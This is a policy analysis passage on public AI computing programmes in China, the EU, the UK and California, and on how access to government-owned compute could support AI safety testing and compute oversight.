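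A related programme designates eight national computing hubs and puts data centres in western provinces, where clean energy is cheaper. Cities have also launched more than 30 AI computing centres. Local governments fund and run some of these facilities within a national framework. As a result, the state as a whole can add capacity quickly, but the central government doesn't necessarily control each machine. The centres use different kinds of chips, which are hard to combine for a single large job.

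It is unclear whether the network works as an official compute index. Its operators must keep some inventory, because they need to know which connected centres have suitable chips free before they send a job to another city. The inventory would be a national count only if private owners also had to register their machines. Nagar and Eaves do not describe such a requirement or report that the central government monitors the connected centres' capacity.

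The Chinese government publishes national totals. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reported 788 exaFLOP/s of AI compute in mid-2025 (one exaFLOP/s is 10^18 operations per second). If the ministry counted 16-bit operations, that equals about 800,000 H100s. This is plausible given Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The ministry's total is a national compute index in the loose sense, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the network.

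### How an owner can use access for oversight

The operator of a public machine can refuse access to it, which gives a government a form of oversight that needs no new law. The most basic step is to check who applicants are, who funds them and what they plan to do. An unknown company asking for 10,000 chips would need much more scrutiny than a university group studying protein folding.

After approving a project, a supercomputer's owner can track its size. The machine's scheduling records, like a cloud company's bills, show how many chips each account used and for how long. If a project runs 2,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their 16-bit speed, the operator can estimate that it used up to 2 × 10^24 FLOP. At that speed, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 7 million H100-hours. An operator could set an alert at one million H100-hours and ask the user what the job was for. This would catch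 a large training run early, but not a dangerous fine-tuning job, which might take only a few hundred GPU-hours.

Many operators already collect this kind of information for other reasons. ACCESS, an American programme that gives researchers time on supercomputers, uses logged information for accounting, monitoring and security. PetaSC's *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy*, which governs a Bulgarian supercomputer, applies to commercial customers as well as to researchers who get their time from EuroHPC. Each project's leader has to sign the policy, so one person is responsible for accepting the rules.

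An owner could also require a safety plan for the largest projects. The plan might list which dangerous abilities the developer will test for, what results would make the developer stop, and how it will protect the model's weights. The owner could release compute in stages, so that a project got its next million GPU-hours only after passing the agreed tests. The owner could also reserve part of the machine for independent testers, who would otherwise compete with other users for time.

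### The 2023 response to the UK review

The case for using public compute in this way dates from at least 2023, when an expert panel's Future of Compute Review recommended that the British government build an AI Research Resource. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* welcomed the investment but called the review a missed opportunity to lead in compute governance. Whittlestone and Avin wrote the response with Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Girish Sastry of OpenAI. Several of them had supported the resource in their evidence to the review.

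Their main complaint was that the review acknowledged that AI using large amounts of compute posed "novel risks", but only in a short paragraph with no recommendations attached. They wanted the government to explore four ideas:

- **Tiered access.** Users who wanted more compute from the AI Research Resource would have to show that they would use it responsibly or submit their systems to outside review.
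- **Reports on large training runs.** AI companies would report runs above a very high threshold, and might later need a licence for them. The government could start with a voluntary pilot.
- **Customer checks.** Companies that supply very large amounts of compute would have to know who their customers were.
- **Access to existing models.** The resource would give academics access to frontier models through the developers' interfaces, as well as machine time.

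Whittlestone and colleagues argued that these measures would affect only a small number of high-risk AI projects. Tiered access would have been the easiest of the four to introduce, because the government would already be deciding who could use its machine. But it would have had little effect on the companies that most worried them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not need a British research computer to train their models, so the extra duties would have applied mainly to universities and smaller firms. The reporting and customer checks were better aimed at the large developers, but they would have required legislation or voluntary cooperation.

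The paper argues that if public compute is partly meant to let academics scrutinise frontier models, giving them access to the models may achieve this more directly than giving them chips. This proposal holds up particularly well now that the most capable models are closed-weight and a thorough test can use billions of tokens.

### Conditions in current programmes

None of the EU, Indian or Chinese programmes clearly requires independent safety testing in return for compute. Davies and Vipra found that most jurisdictions were exploring conditions on access, most commonly open publication and the use of particular licences. Some programmes also had rules on development practices and safety, but Davies and Vipra describe specific mechanisms as underdeveloped. They list registration of large language models among China's access conditions. Officials could use registration to learn which models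 exist, but it is a weaker condition than a test.

EuroHPC JU asks users of the EU's AI factories to acknowledge the resources in their publications, contribute to public events and submit a report when they finish. The report could help officials learn what a project did, but it arrives too late to prevent a problem.

The gigafactory regulation gives governments stronger powers. Each site must submit an annual audit report and data on how people used the EU's share of the site's time, which would be at most about a sixth. It also needs approval from a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the countries that fund the site, for major changes in ownership and for access agreements with foreign organisations that might threaten the EU's interests or security. These powers mostly concern foreign influence and public money, and the regulation does not require users to write a safety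 plan or have their models tested.

According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, AI developed in the gigafactories will follow EU standards on safety, security and ethics. This adds little to the AI Act's existing duties unless the contracts for individual sites include a way to check compliance.

Conditions on access would matter more at a gigafactory than on the British machine of 2023, because its users could train models above the AI Act's compute threshold. The EU's 17% share of a site with 100,000 chips would equal 17,000 chips, which could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a 90-day run even if they were only H100s.

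The regulation also allows the EU to give free computing time to competitively selected projects that develop "open-frontier AI models". This is the best opportunity for a testing requirement, since nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. The EU could require independent testing in the competition's rules and support it with computing time it already controls.

Officials could also reserve time for testers without changing the regulation, which lets EuroHPC's governing board set special rules for strategic and security projects. Public bodies can use the EU's share free of charge. The EU's AI Office could therefore probably get time for its own evaluations if the board agreed to prioritize them.

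Davies and Vipra support requiring responsible practices and safety testing as conditions of use, but warn that overly restrictive rules could deter valuable research. A safety plan that takes a month to write would be a small burden for a project using 5,000 chips but an unreasonable one for a student using four. Tiered access addresses this problem fairly well because the requirements increase with the amount of compute.

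### Dependence, ageing and scale

Public compute usually relies on the same chip companies as private compute. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that public investment in AI will mostly benefit one concentrated industry or another, whether governments pay for cloud services or buy GPUs. The gigafactories support this argument, since El Derecho reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help bidders get hardware. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*, a March 2026 letter on behalf of over 3,000 European AI companies, the European AI Forum stressed that European users should not depend solely on foreign technology providers.

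Subsidised rental has a similar problem. Some of Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that governments can end up paying for deals between large domestic companies that want to train models and large foreign companies that sell the hardware. Governments that insist on AI chips also weaken their bargaining position, because fewer companies can supply those chips.

Davies and Vipra suggest that public facilities reserve some capacity for testing chips from smaller companies and choose equipment that works with several suppliers' products. They accept that most countries have almost no chance of making advanced chips at home soon. For oversight, relying on Nvidia is less serious than relying on a cloud company. Nvidia does not normally see what runs on a chip after selling it, whereas a cloud company that also develops AI could be hosting tests of its own models.

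Public machines also age quickly, and traditional procurement often took more than five years. ARCHER2, a British national supercomputer, uses only general-purpose processors, and some of Davies and Vipra's interviewees considered this the wrong choice because such processors are poorly suited to AI research. If the world's AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, even a well-chosen cluster would lose more than 99% of its share of the total in five years unless it expanded. Five years is also the minimum period for which the EU keeps its share of a gigafactory. Subsidised rental avoids much of the ageing problem, because users can switch to newer chips whenever a provider offers them.

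An ageing machine can remain useful for testing. An eight-GPU server that can run today's best open-weight model will still run that model in five years, and researchers who study small models rarely need the latest chips. Age becomes a problem when new models do not fit in the machine's memory or when each test takes so much compute that older chips are too slow.

The gap in scale between public and private compute is also large. If all seven gigafactories opened with 100,000 B200s each, together they would have about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Public bodies would control only about a third of the gigafactories' capacity. Nagar and Eaves estimate that the American pilot provided the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, which they consider too little for the country's researchers.

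This is a strong objection to the idea that public compute will let universities compete with the leading developers. It is a much weaker objection to using public compute for oversight, because testing a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that most researchers and start-ups need small clusters, technical support and better software. Spending everything on chips would therefore be a mistake, since a smaller cluster with engineers to help its users could easily produce more evaluations than a larger one without them.

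### Industrial policy

More broadly, the AI Now Institute argues that governments spend public money on AI to gain economic and geopolitical advantage while presenting the spending as a benefit to society. It describes a "de-risking state", in which the government takes most of the risk of a new venture and private companies take much of the profit. EuroHPC JU uses almost the same language about the gigafactories, saying that public money will make the government an "anchor customer" and "de-risk" the private investment.

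Such a policy can also conflict with regulation. In one of the institute's essays, Max von Thun argues that the desire to promote European AI companies led some policymakers to undermine parts of the AI Act. In another, Matt Davies warns that Britain's AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, risked becoming a provider of voluntary services to large companies. A government with a stake in a gigafactory's commercial success might likewise hesitate to impose strict conditions on the companies that rent most of its capacity.

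Davies and Vipra recommend that independent advisory bodies help manage public compute, with members from universities, civil society and both small and large companies. They also want published criteria for funding decisions and a waiting period before officials can take jobs with the companies concerned. The gigafactory regulation provides some similar protection. It requires independent experts to help select the sites, and hosting agreements must contain extra safeguards against conflicts of interest when a technology supplier belongs to the group running a site. But these safeguards concern suppliers and would not stop a government from treating a major tenant leniently to keep the site profitable. Decisions about safety conditions would therefore be better left to a regulator with no responsibility for the site's finances.

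## The United Kingdom's AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) comprises the United Kingdom's main public AI machines. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set it up with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, to relieve a shortage of public computing for AI. The government pays for the machines outright and has promised its own model testers a share of their capacity, so the UK is probably the clearest case of public compute with an official link to oversight.

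### The machines and the 2030 target

The £250 million first phase paid for two supercomputers. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines a general-purpose processor with a GPU about as fast as an H100. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* puts the machine's cost at £225 million. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, was much smaller and used Intel chips.

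In January 2026, DSIT's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance among plans* (2026) announced a sixfold increase in supercomputing capacity. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists a newer Cambridge machine, Zenith, in place of Dawn. It also names AMD as a partner, so AMD probably supplied Zenith's chips.

DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promises over £1 billion to raise AIRR's capacity from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025 to 420 by 2030. The Roadmap does not state the numerical precision behind these figures, but the 2025 figure appears to assume 8-bit calculations in a mode where the chip skips some of the zeros. Divided among Isambard-AI's chips, 21 exaFLOPS is about 3.9 × 10^15 operations per second each, which is twice an H100's ordinary 8-bit peak and matches the speed Nvidia quotes for that mode. Most AI work does not use it. If DSIT counts the same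 way in 2030, the target is equivalent to about 106,000 H100s.

It could also be much less, because newer chips can work with 4-bit numbers. About 23,000 B200s would meet the target if counted at their fastest 4-bit speed, but they amount to only about 54,000 H100-equivalents. A government that wants its target to also serve as a measure of national capacity should state the numerical precision the target assumes.

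Twentyfold growth in five years is also slower than the recent growth of the world's AI compute, which has been 2.6-fold a year. If that continued, the world's total would grow almost 120-fold over the same period, and AIRR's share would fall to about a sixth of its original level.

The Roadmap describes plans to combine dedicated supercomputers with rented cloud capacity, and to let private partners help design, build and possibly operate the machines. This should make expansion faster. But if a company operates part of AIRR, DSIT will need a contract that requires the company to give it the job records and keep test material confidential.

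### What Isambard-AI could train

Isambard-AI could supply 47.7 million GPU-hours a year if it ran continuously. At 40% of its 16-bit speed, a chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 69 million GPU-hours. That would occupy the whole machine for nearly 18 months. A run the size of Grok 4's would take more than seven years.

The whole machine could perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in under eight weeks. But every other project would have to stop, and no ordinary grant is nearly large enough.

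This could change by 2030. If AIRR had 106,000 H100-equivalents in a single connected system, it could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about four weeks. The planned mix of sites and cloud services makes a run of that size unlikely, but individual projects could well become large enough to need a safety review.

### Access routes and grants

AIRR is free for scientists, public bodies, start-ups and other small companies, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Applicants choose a route that suits the size of their project. The last column here shows the largest training run that each grant could support, again at 40% of 16-bit speed:

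| Route | Intended users | Maximum grant | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and people testing code | 10,000 GPU-hours over three months | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| Open Access | Researchers and AI developers in priority fields | 1.4 million GPU-hours over six or 12 months | 2 × 10^24 |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups backed by the government's venture fund | 1 million GPU-hours | 1.4 × 10^24 |

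There is also a Rapid Access route for small and medium-sized organisations. The Gateway limit comes from Startup Networks' repost of the official call.

Even a Gateway grant is enough for a useful test of an open-weight model. Twelve of Isambard-AI's chips have about 1,150 gigabytes of GPU memory, which can hold a model with 700 billion 8-bit parameters. With 10,000 GPU-hours, those chips could run the model for almost five weeks.

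UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* explains how applicants compete for Open Access grants, which start at 50,000 GPU-hours. Each applicant reviews up to five other applications, and anyone who misses the review deadline is automatically rejected. UKRI then sorts the applications into three tiers. The top tier gets computing time first, and the middle tier gets what is left. If there is not enough for everyone in the middle tier, selection is partly random. UKRI and DSIT make the final decision.

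An independent evaluator would not fit easily into this route, whose priority fields are AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. A study of whether a model deceives its users might qualify as AI for scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms and software tools, but it would compete with projects that promise scientific breakthroughs. Some early supporters of AIRR had different priorities. The *Future of compute review* submission of evidence, written for the review that proposed AIRR, recommended more compute for academics and specifically mentioned those working on AI safety and security.

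Applicants must explain how they will handle ethical issues and conduct their research responsibly, and reviewers score the answer. This requirement is a weak version of the tiered access that Whittlestone and colleagues proposed in 2023. The same criterion applies to a project using 50,000 GPU-hours and one using 28 times as many. The reviewers are also fellow applicants, who may know little about dangerous capabilities. UKRI could fix this fairly cheaply by sending only the largest proposals to a specialist.

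### The AI Security Institute's priority access

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has "priority access" to over £1.5 billion of compute in AIRR and the exascale supercomputing programme. (An exascale machine performs at least 10^18 high-precision operations per second.) The £1.5 billion must be the cost of the machines, since it would pay for six or seven Isambard-AIs, which is more compute than AISI has to itself. The exascale programme presumably means the national supercomputer planned for Edinburgh, which has a budget of up to £750 million and is not due to open until 2027.

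AISI does not explain what "priority" means or say how many GPU-hours it can use. The word could mean reserved capacity, since the Roadmap promises AISI a dedicated track with sustained access, or it could mean a place at the front of the queue. UKRI's terms allow UKRI and DSIT to pause other users' access for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements", though the terms do not name AISI.

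The difference between a reserved share and priority access would matter most when a new model came out and the machine was full. AISI could start testing that day if it had a reserved share, but priority access would mean waiting for officials to interrupt someone else's project, and UKRI promises that project's users as much notice as possible.

The Roadmap says AISI will use its capacity to evaluate models, attack them in red-team tests and analyse frontier risks. Neither the Roadmap nor AISI's description of its resources says how much compute AISI has used or which evaluations ran on AIRR, so outsiders cannot judge the results of this commitment. AISI could publish its annual GPU-hours by broad category without revealing anything useful about a secret test.

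AISI has an advantage over other users because it decides how to divide its own allocation. It doesn't have to describe a sensitive experiment to rival applicants or persuade a research council that the work will help the economy. This is sensible for a body that may need to test a model at short notice.

Even five per cent of Isambard-AI's capacity would give AISI about 2.4 million GPU-hours a year. Training a hundred small models to study corrupted data, as in the earlier example, would take about 8,300 GPU-hours, so AISI could run an experiment of that size nearly 300 times a year. But AIRR helps little with AISI's tests of closed models, which depend more on early access to the models and on AISI's budget of £66 million a year.

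AISI also has to share the machine with users supported under the government's industrial policy. The Sovereign AI Unit, which runs the venture fund, has a dedicated track. The University of Bristol's announcement names six start-ups that will receive computing time alongside the fund's first equity investment. If each used a million GPU-hours, they would together use about 13% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. The government would then have to choose whether to give computing time to a start-up it had backed or to an evaluation that AISI considered urgent.

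### The 2026 evaluation

The consultancy London Economics evaluated the first phase of AIRR under a contract worth £265,224. Under the brief, reproduced in Bidstats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*, the evaluators had to assess whether AIRR had improved access to compute and whether this had led to more scientific output, a skilled AI workforce, wider adoption of AI and "safer AI". Their remit therefore included oversight, at least in a loose sense.

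The government published the results in November 2026. Michael Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. In a survey, the vast majority of users said the benefits of AIRR outweighed the time and resources needed to get access. About two-fifths said it had led to new innovations, products or services. The evaluators also found that the people who run the machines had become more skilled and that universities and industry cooperated more. They called the speed of the set-up "remarkable".

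Salmon reports no findings about safer AI. It may have been too early for any, since the study is a baseline evaluation of the set-up and first period of use. A later evaluation could count the models that AISI or independent researchers tested on AIRR, the flaws they found and how many of those flaws developers fixed as a result.

The survey is better evidence that users like AIRR than that it was worth £250 million. Users compared its benefits with the effort of getting access, a test that a free service can pass easily. A user who credits AIRR with a new product may also have been able to develop it on a commercial cloud, though later or at greater expense.

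Capacity met demand during the period London Economics studied, but the evaluators saw early signs of strain as the Sovereign AI start-ups and other new users arrived. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI also fell from 11th to 15th in the TOP500 ranking of the world's supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

A companion study of Britain's public investment in AI compute estimates a return of £6 for every pound of public spending. Salmon gives this central estimate but not the calculation behind it. Any such figure depends heavily on how much of the benefit the researchers attribute to the machines and how much they think would have happened anyway. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026) estimates a return of £8.30 per pound over five years for ARCHER2, which is poorly suited to AI.

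Neither ratio helps much in deciding how much compute AISI should have. An evaluation that leads a developer to fix a dangerous model could be extremely valuable, but it produces no sales, and nobody can observe the harm it prevented. A department that ranked AIRR's users by economic return would probably undervalue testing.

### The Technopolis demand estimate

A separate government-commissioned study by the consultancy Technopolis tried to measure how much AI compute British users need. Salmon reports that the study put current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The current figure is hard to believe because it implies about four million H100s running constantly, more than twice as many H100-equivalents as OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

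The power these chips would need makes the problem clearer. This table uses the earlier figures of 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 2 kilowatts per B200, including overheads:

| | Current, low | Current, high | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-hours a year | 33 billion | 40 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| H100s running constantly | 3.8 million | 4.6 million | 126 million |
| Power if all are H100s | 5.3 GW | 6.4 GW | 176 GW |
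| Power if all are B200s | 3.3 GW | 4.0 GW | 109 GW |

Britain does not have that much data centre capacity. The Roadmap forecasts a need for at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable capacity by 2030 and calls this three times the data centre capacity available in 2025, which implies about 2 gigawatts in that year. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) also puts the connected total at about 2 gigawatts, using figures from the energy regulator and the grid operator. DSIT says most existing sites are designed for ordinary business computing. The 2031 figure would take more power than all the data centres now waiting for a grid connection, which have asked for about 73 gigawatts.

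Some of the demand could be for machines abroad, since British companies rent foreign cloud services. But even if Technopolis had counted all of Google DeepMind's worldwide compute as British, that would have added only about 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

The total also conflicts with another of the study's findings. Technopolis estimates that national facilities meet around 15% of current demand, which would be 5 to 6 billion GPU-hours a year. That is more than 100 times what Isambard-AI, the country's most powerful public machine, could supply. Confusing millions with billions would not fully explain the discrepancy, because a total of 33 to 40 million hours would be less than Isambard-AI's capacity alone.

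The 15% may be a share of users or survey answers, unrelated to the total in hours. Technopolis and London Economics' questionnaire, *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, asked about current and expected use of such computing. Technopolis warns that the respondents probably included too many users of national facilities. Scaling up from a skewed sample to the whole country could easily produce a large error, particularly if a few respondents were very heavy users.

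The growth rate is more plausible than the starting point. Growth from 33–40 billion hours to 1.1 trillion in about five years is roughly a doubling every year, which is slower than the recent growth in the world's AI compute. But it is much faster than the growth in another official forecast. The UK government said in a press release that it expected demand for advanced compute to rise 5.7-fold by 2035. The two forecasts may use different definitions of demand, so a chart showing both would need an explanation.

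A regulator should not use the Technopolis total as a national compute index. Even a correct estimate of demand would include work that British users send abroad and leave out foreign customers' use of machines in Britain. Electricity also limits the compute in Britain to far below that total. If all 2 gigawatts of Britain's data centre capacity powered H100s, it could run about 1.4 million of them, and the real number must be far smaller.

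According to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026), the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee has opened an inquiry into the UK's computing infrastructure, including electricity costs, grid connections and the supply of advanced processing capacity. The committee could get better figures by asking officials how many accelerators are in Britain and asking AISI how many GPU-hours it has used.

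## CalCompute and the United States federal programmes

Britain built its public AI machines without an official count of the accelerators in the country. California's SB 53 of 2025 calls for both an inventory of the state's computing and a plan for a public cluster called CalCompute, but the state does not yet have the inventory or the cluster.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

CalCompute first appeared in SB 1047, a California bill of February 2024 on the safety of the largest AI models. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists the bill's main requirements as safety protocols, annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours and a new regulatory board. Under an amended version in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the state's Department of Technology would have hired consultants to create CalCompute. CalCompute's "primary focus" would have been research into deploying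 large AI models safely and securely, and "fostering equitable innovation".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom objected that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was being used in a high-risk setting. His objection was to the thresholds rather than to public compute, and the bill's sponsors brought CalCompute back the next year in SB 53. Nagar and Eaves note that CalCompute was one of only two provisions in an early version of SB 53. Newsom signed a much longer version on September 29, 2025.

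SB 53 made CalCompute less ambitious, calling only for a plan where SB 1047 had called for the state to create a cluster. It also broadened CalCompute's purpose, which is now to advance "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI by supporting research that benefits the public and by widening access to compute. A California Assembly committee's analysis described CalCompute as supporting AI research and safety testing, but the CalCompute section of the law doesn't mention testing. Whoever runs the cluster could reserve time for evaluators but would not have to.

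SB 53 also uses compute to determine which developers it covers. Its threshold of 10^26 operations counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025), which makes it better suited to reasoning models than a threshold that covers only pre-training. Developers above the threshold with annual revenue over $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. But their published reports do not have to state how much compute a model took to train or where the chips are, so they will not help the people compiling the state's inventory.

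### What the statute asks for

The CalCompute section, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, gives the planning to a 14-member consortium within the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), the department that manages much of the state's administration. The members would come from universities, national laboratories, labour unions, public interest groups and the technology field. GovOps would send their report to the Legislature by January 1, 2027, covering:

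- California's existing public, private and nonprofit cloud computing infrastructure
- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, and possible sources of money
- how to govern it
- the terms of use, including how to choose users and projects
- the state's technology workforce, and any proposed partnerships with companies

CalCompute would have to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and the staff to run it and help its users. It therefore could not rely entirely on subsidised rental, which is India's main approach. The consortium should try to place CalCompute within the University of California.

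The inventory, the first item on the list, would be a weak tool for oversight because the section gives the consortium no power to demand figures from companies. The section also refers to cloud infrastructure without mentioning accelerators, so a company might reasonably argue that a cluster it uses only for its own research falls outside the inventory. The consortium dissolves once GovOps submits the report, so the law provides for only one count.

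Even a perfect count of the compute located in California would miss much of the compute that matters to the state. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) says that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there. One of them, Anthropic, uses Amazon's site in Indiana and rents Colossus 1 in Tennessee. California has jurisdiction over these companies because they do business in the state, and it could ask them how much compute they use, wherever the machines are.

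### A consortium without a budget

Under its last line, the CalCompute section takes effect only if the Legislature funds it. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that the state left the initiative out of its budget during a review in May 2026. On a plain reading of the statute, the duty to form a consortium and deliver a report has therefore never taken effect. State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in an official list of reports owed to the Legislature, nevertheless gives the January deadline.

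An independent group already working with GovOps then formed its own consortium. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that the agency "gave us their blessing". The group includes researchers from seven California universities, among them Stanford and the University of Southern California. But under the statute, the agency's secretary and legislative leaders choose the members, so a self-organised consortium has less formal authority than one appointed that way.

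CalCompute, the nonprofit behind the work, also has very little money. It describes itself in a funding request as "not a government agency", and it asked donors for $3,700 for AI tools to help write the report and $10,000 to rent compute for researchers. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, $10,000 would pay for a thousand attempts at hacking tasks. That is enough for one decent test, but only a fortieth of the value of the credits used in METR's investigation of OpenAI.

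The planned uses of the $10,000 are sensible for such a small sum. They include comparing models on standard tests, reproducing published findings and checking how well open-weight models resist misuse. This work could all start on a few rented chips, and the state might learn from the results how much staff and computing time a testing service would need.

New York's Empire AI is a research consortium that gives the state's leading universities access to high-performance computing for what Nagar and Eaves call "certain responsible AI research". In 2024 the state committed up to $275 million towards a planned $400 million, with universities and private donors due to provide the rest. This funding has allowed Empire AI to put machines into use, and it has also joined the California consortium. However, its funding is for general public-interest research, and it has no official duty to test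 frontier models.

### The map of California's capacity

The consortium intends to publish its report by January 1, 2027. Romo told StateScoop that the report will identify which public bodies and communities already have compute, which lack it, and how it could be shared. The group then hopes to turn the survey into a map that it keeps up to date. This would go further than the statute, which calls for a single report, and would make California's survey a compute index in the sense used here.

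The map's coverage is not yet clear. The nonprofit's plan includes University of California clusters, national laboratories and the large commercial cloud companies, whereas Romo mainly describes public and community organisations. The narrower version would be much easier to complete, because public bodies have less reason to keep their machines secret. It would also track a growing sector. Echelman (2026) reports in *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* that some colleges are building data centres and designing alternatives to ChatGPT, and that the community colleges and the University of California are discussing an expansion.

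A map of public capacity could be very useful to an evaluator looking for machine time, particularly if it listed each cluster's chips, memory, waiting time and rules on outside users. A simple total would be misleading. El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, but the federal government uses it mainly for classified nuclear weapons work. Including it in the state's public compute would greatly exaggerate what a university could use to test a model.

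A regulator would learn less from such a map, since the companies that train frontier models mostly use private or commercial machines. To learn about those machines, the state would need a reporting requirement like the one in the revoked 2023 federal order. SB 53 could be amended to add one. In the simplest version, large developers would report their total compute to the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives their confidential risk assessments.

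### SB 813 and the independent verifiers

In 2026 California also passed SB 813, which creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors that GovOps has recognised as expert in assessing the risks of AI. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the final text, gives the date of Newsom's signature as September 9, 2026. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes both laws as part of a wider movement among the states, with an Illinois law signed in July requiring major developers to undergo an independent audit every year.

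SB 813 required GovOps to set its criteria for verifiers by January 1, 2028, and Newsom's executive order moved the deadline up to May 1, 2027. A verifier will have to show that it has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest, and operates and is managed independently of the company it assesses. It can accept payment from that company at market rates, as long as the amount does not depend on the result. GovOps must also set up a procedure for deciding when to suspend a verifier or end its recognition.

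The law doesn't say who should supply the verifiers' compute. A verifier could buy tokens out of its fee, like any other expense. If it instead relied on a developer's free credits to read thousands of transcripts, as METR's team did, the developer could arguably call them payment in kind, while a critic could say that the verifier depended on the developer for its operations. GovOps could settle this in its criteria, for example by requiring verifiers to buy their own tokens or disclose any they receive free.

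The criteria could also cover token budgets. Applicants must describe the benchmarks, technologies and methods they propose to use, so GovOps could ask how much compute they will allow for each attempt. Otherwise a verifier could save money by stopping its tests early and then truthfully report that the model had failed.

The main weakness of SB 813 is that it does not require developers to hire a verifier. An early version gave them an incentive to do so, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Illinois's law gives developers a stronger reason to pay for audits, though not necessarily from organisations California has recognised.

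Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California laws because they would create state rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws. SB 813 partly addresses the alliance's objection by directing GovOps to align its procedures with existing audit standards where practicable, and to accept audits done for similar rules elsewhere.

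### The November 2026 state report

Newsom's order also gave GovOps until November 16, 2026, to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The order listed four subjects: verifiers based inside AI companies, independent checks of the companies' safety documents, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and broader incident reporting. GovOps also included public compute, which the order had not listed.

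The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes much stronger powers than California has now. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) highlights its proposals for mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's training and use, emergency shutdown orders and limits on AI that designs its own successors. GovOps prepared the recommendations with four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

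StateScoop reports that GovOps wants CalCompute to be publicly owned and operated, so that independent researchers can test advanced systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security flaws. Developers would fund it through a surcharge on the fees they pay to verifiers. This would bring CalCompute back close to its purpose in SB 1047.

The surcharge has a clear advantage over free credits because developers would provide the money without choosing who got it. A researcher could publish a result a company disliked without worrying that the company would refuse to supply tokens next time. The company might still refuse access to its model, and most of the models California is concerned about are closed-weight. GovOps's proposal for compulsory testing could solve that problem, but only for the testers it covers. If only official verifiers have a right of access, a university researcher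 with plenty of computing time on CalCompute would still need the developer's permission.

The surcharge may also raise too little for the machine GovOps has in mind. If ten developers each paid verifiers $5 million a year, a 10% surcharge would raise $5 million a year, enough to buy a trillion tokens at the illustrative price of $5 per million. But at that rate, it would take decades to pay for a machine like Isambard-AI, which cost £225 million. A surcharge of this size would be better suited to buying tokens and renting servers than to building a large cluster.

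A surcharge on verifiers' fees would raise money only if developers hired verifiers, so the Legislature would probably have to make testing compulsory first. While testing is voluntary, a surcharge would also make it more expensive and give developers another reason to avoid it. SB 813 contains no surcharge. An earlier version would have let a state commission charge verifiers fees to cover its own costs, but legislators removed that power before the bill passed.

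### Oversight or a wider public purpose

GovOps's emphasis on testing has some outside support. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and on public bodies to check their claims. It concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating AI. The study addresses how to implement SB 53 and does not argue for any particular machine, but a state that wants to check companies' claims needs testers who can afford to do so.

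Romo supports GovOps's recommendations but considers oversight "such a small aspect" of CalCompute's purpose. He thinks oversight is very important but does not meet communities' larger need for some control over private AI companies. He wants universities, nonprofits and community organisations that cannot afford commercial services to have access too, and a say in how people develop and use the technology.

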